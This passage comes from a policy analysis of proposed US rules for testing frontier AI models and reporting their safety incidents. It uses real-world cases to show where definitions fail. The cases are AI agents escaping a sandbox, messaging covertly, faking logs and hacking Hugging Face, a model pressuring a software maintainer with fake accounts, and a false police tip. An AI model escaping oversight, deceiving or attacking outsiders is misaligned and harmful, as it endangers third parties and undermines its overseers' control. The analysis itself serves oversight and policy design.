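The market for private verifiers would be small. In its comments on OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. Five customers might support two or three verifiers, too few for the competitive marketplace Fathom hopes for. METR's work with both Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that experienced assessors are already scarce.

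The July text could make a shortage of verifiers worse. Once the Under Secretary has licensed one verifier that can take a client, every existing very large developer has a year to hire a licensed verifier. If that verifier could take only one company and no others had qualified by the deadline, the remaining developers would face daily penalties even though they had no one to hire. A court or the attorney general would probably be lenient, but Congress could easily tie the deadline to the number of clients that licensed verifiers can take.

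The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an industry critic's complaint about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime". The July text partly addresses this by limiting licensed verification to the very largest companies, for whom the fees would be small next to $10 billion in AI spending. A shortage of experts would be a bigger problem for them than the fees, since the people qualified to verify a frontier model are often the people the labs want to hire. That shortage would affect government evaluators as well.

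## Testing by the government before release

No statute requires a developer to let the federal government test a frontier model before release. The government still tests some models under CAISI's agreements with individual companies and through a separate NSA-led review set up by Trump's June order. S. 2938 and the SAFE draft would make testing compulsory.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

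CAISI looks for abilities that threaten national security. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as CAISI's main concerns. In a cyber test, evaluators might give a model a program with a flaw they know about, then see whether the model can find the flaw and write software to exploit it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to pre-release reviews in May 2026, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026).

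These agreements give CAISI access to a model but no authority over it. If CAISI found that Sedge's new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it could warn other agencies and the company, but Sedge could still release the model.

CAISI is poorly equipped for this work. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. A director who started in April lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has filled in since then. CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

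It also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of the bills predate the change and use the old name. In October the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

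### How the June order's review works

The other review comes from Executive Order 14409, which puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge and has them consult the Commerce Department through NIST. The lobbying firm BGR Group (2026) found that a May draft of the order had left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultations.

Suppose Sedge wants to give its new model to a few electricity companies on 1 May and to the public on 1 June. If it takes part, the process would run roughly like this:

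1. While the model is still in development, Sedge asks the government whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials run a classified set of tests of the model's hacking ability. The director of the NSA compares the results with a threshold, consults other officials and decides.
3. If the model is covered, Sedge can give the government access for up to 30 days before 1 May, under rules that protect its trade secrets.
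4. Sedge and the government choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early, such as the electricity companies, so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, so the government could see Sedge's model on 1 April, two months before the public does. News reports, such as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, usually describe the 30 days instead as a preview before public release. The 30 days are a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and BGR Group reports that some industry officials wanted 14.

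The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI's agreements fill this gap for the companies that have signed them.

The order also sets no consequence for a bad test result. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and Sedge decides what to do next.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework for these reviews. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date. The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train its model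 to do badly on them, but that does not explain why the public cannot know how long a review takes or who sees the results.

### Do companies need approval?

In December, Hashim and colleagues described the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". If they are right, the United States already has, without a vote in Congress, a licensing system for frontier models.

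The order's text does not support this, because it calls the framework voluntary and says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. If Sedge changed its mind after ten days and released its model, it would not violate the order. The Associated Press report from November doesn't describe an approval system either, and says that the government has largely trusted the industry to police itself.

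There is some evidence of pressure, though. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to let the United States review their new models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them. The explanation was "because they're American companies". A company that wants federal contracts, or the administration's help against state laws, has reasons to agree to a request it could legally refuse. In June, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had called the order "voluntary in form", pointing to the classified benchmarks and the review period.

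Testing is still legally voluntary, but that description probably understates the pressure on the largest companies. Evidence that they need approval in practice would be a model that the government held back, or a company that refused a review and suffered for it. The framework's secrecy makes such cases hard to check. It also prevents a company from proving that the government treated it worse than a competitor.

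### S. 2938 and the Energy Department

The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme and require every developer above the bill's computing threshold to take part. The duty would begin once a company has taken steps to start a training run. Larch, the startup with little revenue, would have the same duties as the largest labs.

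If the department asks, Larch must hand over whatever the programme needs, which may include the model's code, training data, weights, and details of its design and training. Government testers with skills comparable to a sophisticated attacker's then try to get past the model's safeguards. The programme also collects data on the chance of incidents such as loss of control or "scheming", in which an AI system deceives the people who built or run it. At the end, Larch gets a formal report on the risks.

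Larch can't release its model unless it complies, and the fine for a violation is at least $1 million a day. At that rate, 30 days of fines would equal everything Larch earned in the past three years.

But Larch's model does not have to pass the tests, because the bill sets no standard that a model must meet. The ban on deployment applies only if a developer does not take part or does not provide the information. If the department reported that Larch's model readily explains how to make a nerve agent, Larch could still release it the next day. The bill does not require approval before release, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* refers to "pre-market approvals".

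The bill also doesn't specify whether a developer must wait for the tests to finish before releasing a model. If taking part means only answering the department's requests, Larch could release its model during testing. If it means completing the tests, the department could delay a release indefinitely, because the bill sets no deadline. A smaller problem is that the ban has no separate starting date, so for up to 90 days after enactment companies might need to take part in a programme that did not exist yet. A court would probably excuse them, but adding a sentence to the bill could fix the problem.

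The bill is better understood as a compulsory research programme for companies. Its stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later regulation. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, possibly including licences, and it would update the plan every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department would also have to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". That clause drew attention in 2025, but it would only require the department to write proposals.

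Senator Warner's S. 5061 takes a different route and would turn the NSA's early access to models into a legal duty.

### SAFE's evaluators inside the company

The SAFE sponsors released their discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before "internal or external deployment". The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A bad test result would therefore have much more serious consequences than under S. 2938.

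The word "internal" also affects when testing happens. In the earlier example, Sedge's engineers started using a new model on 10 January, and its customers got access on 20 June. Under the June order, the government might see the model in April or May. Under SAFE, evaluators would test it before 10 January, the first day it could do damage inside the company's own systems.

Having evaluators on site would make this practical. Developers keep training a model after their engineers start using it, and Sedge might give its engineers a new version every week. An outside agency with a 30-day review could not keep up. An on-site team could rerun its automated tests on each version and spend its time on the versions whose results had changed.

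The law would still have to define when internal deployment begins. If a company's own testing does not count as deployment, government evaluators might not see a dangerous model before it escapes during a test, as OpenAI's agent did in July. Letting evaluators watch the company's riskiest tests would help more than having them wait for a finished model.

Evaluators who spend years inside one company may also start to adopt its views, especially if they hope to work there. Bank regulators rotate their examiners between banks to reduce this risk, and Congress could require the same for AI evaluators.

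Most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after enactment, so if Congress passed the bill in June 2027, the evaluators might begin work in December 2028.

| | June executive order | S. 2938 | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A process led by the NSA | Energy Department | Government evaluators inside the company |
| What the developer provides | Access to the model | On request, code, training data, weights and design details | Access inside the company |
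| When | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Duty starts with steps towards a training run | Before internal or external deployment |
| If the developer refuses | No penalty | No deployment, and at least $1 million a day | Civil penalties |
| If the model does badly | No stated consequence | A report, but no ban on release | The Commerce Secretary can block release |

The entry on SAFE's penalties comes from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, which described the November outline.

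### Commerce or Energy?

Commerce's main advantage is that CAISI already does this work. It knows the companies and has experience testing their models, and Davis Wright Tremaine points to its significant concentration of technical expertise. OpenAI's blueprint would strengthen CAISI and make it the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models and measuring recursive self-improvement, according to a summary by the Institute for Security and Technology.

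The Energy Department has better facilities than CAISI. It runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and its national laboratories design and maintain American nuclear weapons. The laboratories already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances who know which facts about nuclear weapons are classified. CAISI would need a lot of time and money to match them. But much of the department's expertise is in physics, and the worst dangers of current models may be in hacking and biology. S. 2938 would also give the department only 90 days to start and, unlike the June draft of the Great American AI Act, doesn't specify a budget.

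That draft would have made CAISI a permanent body in law and authorized $100 million a year for it in fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times CAISI's current funding and slightly more than its British counterpart receives. But an authorization only sets a ceiling, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law, and fiscal 2027 began in October 2026. The draft also kept CAISI's role modest: it would have evaluated AI systems, followed the technology's progress and written voluntary guidelines.

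Congress can split the tests among several agencies. Under the same draft, the Energy Department, NIST and the National Science Foundation would have to set up a shared programme for public and private laboratories to evaluate AI systems. A sensible division would have CAISI deal with the companies and run most of the tests, while the Energy Department's laboratories handle nuclear questions and the NSA runs the most sensitive hacking tests. Sedge would then deal with only one office. The June order comes close to this arrangement, but it puts the NSA in the lead and leaves CAISI's role unclear.

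### Why use government testers?

The main argument for government testing is that some tests require classified information. To find out whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which of its answers are correct, and much of that knowledge is classified. The same is true of some cyberattacks. A private verifier could hire people with clearances, but the government would still have to decide what to share with them. S. 2938 allows for a mix of government and private testing, since it calls for classified assessments by independent third parties where feasible.

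Government testers' salaries also do not depend on whether Sedge likes the result. Representative Maloy, SAFE's Republican sponsor, said that the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes", and government evaluators are more independent of the company than a firm it has hired.

The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. The comparison is useful, although American carmakers certify their own cars and don't need the agency's approval before selling them. The agency's power comes largely from publishing results and from recalls after a sale. Published model weights can't be recalled, so the case for testing before release is stronger for AI than for cars. CAISI compares poorly with the car safety agency because it no longer publishes its results.

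### Capacity and delay

The strongest objection is that the government could not do the work on CAISI's present budget of $10 million. If an expert costs $400,000 a year, including benefits and office space, that budget would pay for 25 people and leave nothing for computers. If ten developers each submitted four models a year and each model needed six people for 30 days, about 20 people would be testing at any given time. That would leave about five to design new tests, and existing tests go out of date quickly.

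SAFE would need more, because teams of ten at five companies would cost $20 million a year at the same rate, twice CAISI's whole budget. A budget of $100 million would cover those teams and leave $80 million for computing, laboratory work and new tests. The $100 million is small compared with the billions the companies spend, and Congress could recover it through a fee on developers. Recruiting the experts would be harder than funding their salaries, and private verifiers would have the same problem.

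Companies also worry about delay. Trump put off signing an earlier version of his order because he thought it could "get in the way" of competing with China, according to techyes. A month's delay matters in this industry, and it also postpones the model's benefits, including its use in finding and fixing software flaws. The June order partly addresses this by giving trusted partners early access. Testing during development would also help, because a company would learn about most problems before setting a release date. A fixed deadline for government testing would probably help most, but S. 2938 lacks one.

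Testing before release cannot catch everything, however long it takes, because users later find abilities that the testers missed and developers connect models to new tools. Biometric Update quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI on S. 2938. He says such testing is important "but it is not enough" and wants the government to collect reports of what goes wrong after release.

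### Political pressure on the testers

A government tester answers to politicians. The Associated Press reports that some critics of CAISI's move towards the White House fear officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Officials could also use testing to hold back a company. If a president disliked Sedge's owner, they could say Sedge's model needed one more test, while finishing a friendlier company's tests in a week. Outsiders could not tell, because the framework and the results are secret.

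Others quoted or described in the same report think that being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more attention and money. They may be right about the money. The SI Force includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), and a testing office with their support could get more done than one that senior officials ignore. But such influence lasts only as long as the president stays interested, and it doesn't make the test results more credible.

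Moving the work to the Energy Department would not solve the problem, because the president can fire its secretary too. Private verifiers are only partly protected, because a political appointee would license them under the July FRONTIER text. Congress could do more by giving the head of testing a fixed term, requiring the same tests for comparable models and making the agency publish a summary of every result by a set date. The summaries could omit secret details.

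Britain's institute could also act as a check, since it works for neither the companies nor the American government and has about eight times CAISI's budget. If its testers reached a different conclusion about the same model, officials in Washington would have to explain why. The White House's request to go first would still allow this, but a long American review could leave the British testers little time before release.

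## Reporting safety incidents to the government

Testing before release misses some problems, and the tests themselves can go wrong. Several proposals therefore require developers to report safety incidents to the government. California has had such a rule since January 2026, but when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, state officials concluded that OpenAI had nothing to report because the break-in did not meet the law's definition of a reportable incident. The proposals differ widely in how they define one.

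### What the July FRONTIER text makes reportable

The July FRONTIER text requires every frontier developer, including one with as little revenue as Larch, to report a "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them without permission
- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises
- loss of control of a frontier model
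- a frontier model deceiving its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Developers do not have to report a model's deception if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. This exception covers only deception, so a developer that loses control of a model during a test still has to report it.

Only the second item requires anyone to have been harmed. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, highlights this feature of the bill. If an intruder copied Sedge's weights and never used them, Sedge would still have to report the theft.

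The bill does not define "loss of control", which is its biggest weakness on incident reporting. Read narrowly, the term covers only cases where nobody can stop the model, and hardly anything that has happened so far would qualify. Read broadly, it covers anything the model does that nobody permitted, even if an engineer could end the run with one command, so an agent deleting a folder against instructions would be a critical safety incident.

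The Under Secretary may write rules on the format and contents of reports, but the bill does not expressly authorize the Under Secretary to define "critical safety incident". The minimum requirements for safety frameworks could help define it, because a framework must explain how the company identifies these incidents, but Larch does not need a framework.

The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June draft's definition of an incident did not require actual harm but left out deception. The July text added deception, cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, and directed reports to the new Under Secretary instead of CAISI.

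California's SB 53 lists the same four kinds of incident, but it counts unauthorised access to weights and loss of control only if they lead to death or bodily injury, according to the unofficial text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A model that took control of a thousand computers without hurting anyone would not count as a loss-of-control incident.

### When the clock starts

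Under the July text, the developer has 72 hours to report an incident from when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The 72 hours can therefore start before anyone at the company has concluded that there was an incident. If a Sedge engineer has read logs showing an agent at work on another company's server, Sedge cannot gain time by postponing the meeting where it decides whether this was an incident.

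The bill does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's, which matters when a company has thousands of staff. Courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs, so a night-shift engineer's knowledge of an incident would probably count.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction over it within 24 hours of discovering it. The wording may create a loophole, because the 72-hour duty applies "except as provided in" the 24-hour rule. A company could argue that calling the local police replaces the report to the Under Secretary, who would then not hear about the most urgent incidents. The sponsors almost certainly meant the company to do both.

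### What happens to a report

The report has to include only the date, information about the incident, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, though the Under Secretary can require more by regulation. The reporting channel must let developers amend their reports "as necessary", but the bill sets no deadline for adding what they learn later.

The Under Secretary has 180 days from enactment to set up the confidential channel. Members of the public can also submit reports through it, so an outside tester could use it, as could a company that a model had attacked. State attorneys general who opt in would receive the reports too. The bill does not expressly exempt these reports or the internal-use summaries from the Freedom of Information Act.

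The Under Secretary must review each developer's report and may then order an extra assessment of a very large developer by a licensed verifier. The text does not require an investigation, a reply to the company or a warning to other developers whose models might do the same thing.

By 1 January 2028, and every year after that, the Under Secretary must send Congress and the president anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents reviewed. The first summary might be nearly empty. If the bill became law on 30 June 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 27 December to open the channel, and the summary would be due five days later.

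### Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act

Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act deals only with reporting, and it covers much more. Once the Commerce Department has designated which models and developers the law applies to, a developer would have to report:

- behaviour in which a model tries to evade human oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or obtain access nobody gave it
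- theft of model weights, or an attempt that had a credible chance of success
- abilities that could seriously help attackers against important software or infrastructure
- evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research, if the developer believes that this could have serious implications for security or safety
- abilities that could help people obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
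- near misses
- anything else that Commerce adds by regulation

The items on abilities apply even if nothing has happened. If Sedge's testers found that a new model could break into power station software, Sedge would have to report this even though the model had never tried it outside the test.

The word "unprompted" weakens the item on AI research, because engineers normally tell their agents what to work on. If an agent invented a much better training method on request, the invention would apparently not be reportable, however much it sped up research.

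The near-miss clause covers harm that was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk, and was prevented only by luck or by someone outside the company. Suppose Sedge's chatbot gives a user a workable plan for attacking a city's water supply, and the user turns out to be a novelist with no intention of trying it. Sedge would have to report this. If Sedge's filter had blocked the answer, the clause would not apply, because the company's own safeguard had worked. This distinction is sensible because the government learns where safeguards are failing without receiving a report on every attack they stop.

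The developer must report within seven days of when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. This deadline is longer than the one in the July FRONTIER text, and the trigger is also a little more lenient because it seems to depend on what the company actually believes. Commerce could set a shorter period, and it would have to require faster reports where there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

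Moran's bill requires more detail than the July text. Developers must report the suspected cause, any attacker, any safeguard that failed and the implications for national security or public safety, to the extent they know them. Commerce must also require follow-up reports as developers learn more. The bill does not create a reporting channel for the public.

Commerce would then have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of a report about imminent or ongoing serious harm. It would have 30 days for reports "submitted under paragraph (2)", which there means follow-up reports. Read literally, the bill would not require Commerce to tell Congress about a less urgent incident that needed no follow-up. The drafters probably meant the other paragraph (2), which lists reportable activities.

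The bill also protects developers that report. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in court, and no government could use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. The bill makes exceptions for responding to a risk and for enforcing the reporting duty. An agency could also pursue the developer over the underlying incident with evidence it obtained independently.

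In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, published by Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, AI Policy Network president Mark Beall praised the bill for giving the government insight into dangerous capabilities "without dictating how companies innovate". But the bill's protections go further and could limit how agencies use the reports. If Sedge reported that its model could evade monitoring, an agency might be unable to cite the report when requiring better monitoring, unless it could present the requirement as a response to the risk.

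### One incident under each deadline

Suppose that all of these rules were in force and covered Sedge's unreleased model when the following happened:

1. On Tuesday 2 March at 09:00, monitoring software flags odd network traffic from an agent running on the model.
2. On Wednesday 3 March at 16:00, an engineer confirms that the agent has left its test environment and is operating computers at a warehouse company.
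3. On Thursday 4 March at 18:00, the warehouse company tells Sedge that a machine under the agent's control has broken a worker's arm, and that other machines are still moving on its commands.

| Rule | Clock starts | Report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| July FRONTIER text, urgent report | Thursday 4 March, 18:00 | Friday 5 March, 18:00 | Law enforcement |
| June draft, urgent report | Thursday 4 March, 18:00 | Friday 5 March, 18:00 | CAISI |
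| July FRONTIER text, ordinary report | Wednesday 3 March, 16:00 | Saturday 6 March, 16:00 | Under Secretary |
| New York | Thursday 4 March, 18:00 | Sunday 7 March, 18:00 | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Thursday 4 March, 18:00 | Sunday 7 March, 18:00 | — |
| Moran's bill | Wednesday 3 March | Wednesday 10 March, or sooner if Commerce requires it | Commerce Secretary |
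| California | Thursday 4 March | Friday 19 March | Office of Emergency Services |

California also has a 24-hour rule for imminent danger, so Sedge would have to alert an appropriate authority there by Friday evening too. Moran's requirement for faster reports would also apply, but Commerce would have to set the deadline. If nobody had been in danger, the June draft would have given Sedge 15 days from Wednesday, until 18 March.

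The state reporting deadlines start running when the worker's arm is injured, a day after those for ordinary federal reports. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, all three state laws require actual harm, while the June draft did not. If the machine had missed the worker, Sedge would probably not have to report to the states, even though the agent would have behaved the same way.

The start of the federal reporting period is debatable. If the alert on Tuesday morning was enough for a reasonable belief, the ordinary report under the July text was due on Friday at 09:00. Sedge would reply that odd traffic is usually harmless, which is a good answer unless earlier alerts had suggested the same problem.

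New York's rule is also ambiguous about when the reporting deadline starts to run. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the deadline as 72 hours from either a determination that an incident occurred or facts that support a reasonable belief that one did. If Sedge's lawyers made their determination on Monday 8 March, the company might claim that it had until Thursday. A cautious company would count from the earlier of the two. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

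### SAFE, MONITOR and OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's blueprint would build on the three state laws, so its reporting rule would probably resemble theirs and set a deadline of 72 hours or 15 days. OpenAI's position may have changed since June. After the Hugging Face incident, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

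SAFE would make the government less dependent on reports, because an on-site evaluator might see an alert and ask about it the same day. The government would still need to require reports of incidents that the evaluators were not watching, such as an AI agent going wrong at a customer's office.

MONITOR's requirement for approval before release would give companies a different reason to be open about incidents. If Sedge hid the warehouse incident and the regulator found out, Sedge would still need the same regulator's approval for its next model. But this incentive works only if the regulator can discover hidden incidents.

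### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident is the best test of these definitions because OpenAI has published a detailed timeline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, and an internal team noticed instances of this in late May. The agents had also found a way to use shared software as a message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that agents were using this message board to move through the company's network, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the alert.

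OpenAI's security team opened an incident on 5 July after an outage, fixed some of the weaknesses and let the evaluations resume. The leaders who handled it did not know about the message board. Between 10 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion a day later. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

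The July FRONTIER text clearly required a report by 23 July at the latest, because the models had left their test environment, gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own network and attacked another company. For weeks, nobody with the authority to stop the models understood what they were doing, so it would be a strained reading for OpenAI to claim that it never lost control because it could stop the runs, and did. The exception for evaluations covers only deception, so it doesn't apply here.

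However, a report on 23 July would have come two days after OpenAI told the public. The bill would have helped much more if the reporting period had started with the alert on 27 June. The report would then have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. The alert would have started that period only if "loss of control" is read broadly enough to cover agents moving through the company's network without permission. Under a narrower reading, the government would not have received a report in time.

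Moran's bill would also require a report, because the models tried to get unauthorised access to other systems. It exempts behaviour seen in an evaluation only if the evaluation alone elicited the behaviour and was designed to do so, the model is not in production, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking of assigned targets, which is very different from attacking an outside company. If OpenAI learned of the incident on 20 July, the report would have been due by 27 July.

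In California, by contrast, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The loss of control did not count because nobody had been injured.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a second reason, that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. I think this reads the exclusion too broadly, because in California too it applies only to deception. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, and a test of hacking ability is not obviously designed to elicit that. If the exclusion doesn't apply, California's decision depends on whether the faked logs demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. The state's answer is defensible,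 but less clear-cut than the official made it sound.

### Claude and the British test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

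The July FRONTIER text does not clearly require a report here. There was no catastrophic harm, and the item on deception does not apply because the model deceived a stranger rather than its developer. The remaining ground is loss of control, but Anthropic was not running the model, so it is unclear what control it could have lost. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk mentions a model evading the control of its developer "or a user", but its definition of an incident does not specify whose control matters. I expect a cautious company would report, though a company could reasonably argue that it did not have to.

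If a report were required, Anthropic would have to make it, because the duty falls on the developer wherever the model is running. The institute would have no duty to tell Anthropic or the American government, although it could probably report through the channel open to the public. Anthropic's 72-hour reporting period would start only when Anthropic learned enough about what had happened.

Moran's bill probably covers this incident, because placing malicious code in someone else's project is an attempt to get unauthorised access, or close to it. Anthropic could invoke the exception for evaluations, but it would be hard to argue that the behaviour was only a product of the test. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. The near-miss clause could also apply if the maintainer's caution prevented serious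 harm.

Under California's law, the absence of any injury again makes a report unnecessary.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In the third, much smaller incident, also in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its models had taken unintended actions on a number of real websites. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

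None of the texts clearly requires a report. Haiku is the smallest model in Anthropic's range, so it may have taken less than 10^26 operations to train, in which case it is not a frontier model under the July text. Even if it is one, sending a form to a website is a loss of control only on the broadest reading. Under Moran's bill, Commerce might not designate a small model, and the near-miss clause would not apply because a false tip that went to a spam folder hardly poses a serious risk to public safety. However, the first item on Moran's list might apply if the model got around a safeguard to send the tip.

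The police still had a fair complaint, since someone could have spent days on a false lead in a murder case. But a shorter reporting deadline would not have solved most of the problem, because the time limit cannot start until the company notices what its model has done. A developer that keeps poor records of its agents' actions will notice late or never, so it will rarely miss a deadline. The law would also need to require monitoring, for example by making companies log what their agents do on outside websites and review the logs within a few days.

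### Too many reports or too few

California's definition of a reportable incident was too narrow to cover the best-known AI incident of the year, even though the state had a law, an agency and a Cal OES web portal ready to receive reports. A spokesperson for the agency told Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Excluding some incidents is reasonable, but an agent escaping from its developer and attacking another company is close to what lawmakers had in mind when they listed loss of control in the law.

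The case for including near misses is that serious accidents often follow smaller ones with the same cause. OpenAI had warnings in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and different people dealt with them. A government office that received reports of all three might have seen the pattern, but it might also have missed it, since its staff would have known far less about OpenAI's network than the people already looking at it. Reporting may help most inside the company, because whoever had to write the three reports would probably have noticed that they were about the same agents.

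Under a broad definition, important reports may get lost. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If all of these counted under the July text, ten companies with similar records would send the Under Secretary more than 800 reports. The Under Secretary's office would have to review each one without a dedicated budget for experts.

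Companies also tend to over-report when they face penalties for failing to report. American banks file millions of reports of suspicious transactions a year, and investigators follow up on only a small share of them. An AI company's lawyers would have the same incentive to report everything, especially if "loss of control" remained undefined.

Two reporting deadlines would probably work best. Congress could keep the 72-hour deadline for incidents in which a model reaches systems outside the company, someone gains unauthorized access to the weights, or people are in danger. Developers could list the rest in the quarterly summary of internal risks that large developers already have to send. The Under Secretary would still see all 80 of OpenAI's incidents but would have to deal urgently with only a few. Moran's near-miss clause would fit well in the 72-hour category, because it covers only serious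 risks that the developer's own safeguards did not stop.

### Who should see the reports

When promoting the FRONTIER Act in July, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, called the Hugging Face incident "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a release from Representative Lori Trahan's office. Under the bill, though, OpenAI's report would have been confidential. The public would have learned about the incident because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to announce it.

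There are good reasons to keep a report secret at first. OpenAI's agents had exploited flaws that nobody else knew about, and publishing the details before the software's makers could fix them would have helped other attackers. A company will also report more frankly and quickly if its first rough account will not be published. Aviation works partly on this principle. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, with some protection from penalties, and NASA publishes the lessons without their names. Moran's bill similarly limits the use of reports against companies, but it does not provide for a public summary, so other developers would learn nothing from the reports.

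Secrecy also keeps information from people who could act on it. Hugging Face publicly announced the attack four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents, and the announcement probably made the connection easier. KQED points out that companies must disclose data breaches in California, but no such rule covers AI developers whose models escape. Google DeepMind and several other developers had disclosed no similar incidents by late July, and outsiders could not tell whether there had been none or the developers had not disclosed them.

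The yearly summaries would not help much. There are so few frontier developers that an anonymized account with any useful detail would identify the company. Readers would know, for example, which company was meant by "One developer's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models." The Under Secretary would have to choose between effectively naming the company and reducing the incident to a number in a table. California's agency will face the same choice with its first summary, due on 1 January 2027. The July text requires the Under Secretary to send the federal summary to Congress and the president, but not to publish it.

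Congress could instead keep the report confidential for a fixed period, say 90 days, and then require the developer to publish a short account naming the company. The redaction rules could protect details that were still dangerous. The delay would give software makers time to fix flaws, and the published account would let other developers check whether their own models had done the same thing.

People harmed by a model should not have to wait 90 days to be told. The July text requires a developer to tell the Under Secretary and, in emergencies, the police, but neither that text nor Moran's bill requires it to tell the victim. OpenAI did notify Hugging Face when it made the connection. Under either bill, a less cooperative developer could file its report on time and leave the victim to work out who had broken in.

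## Protecting model weights from theft

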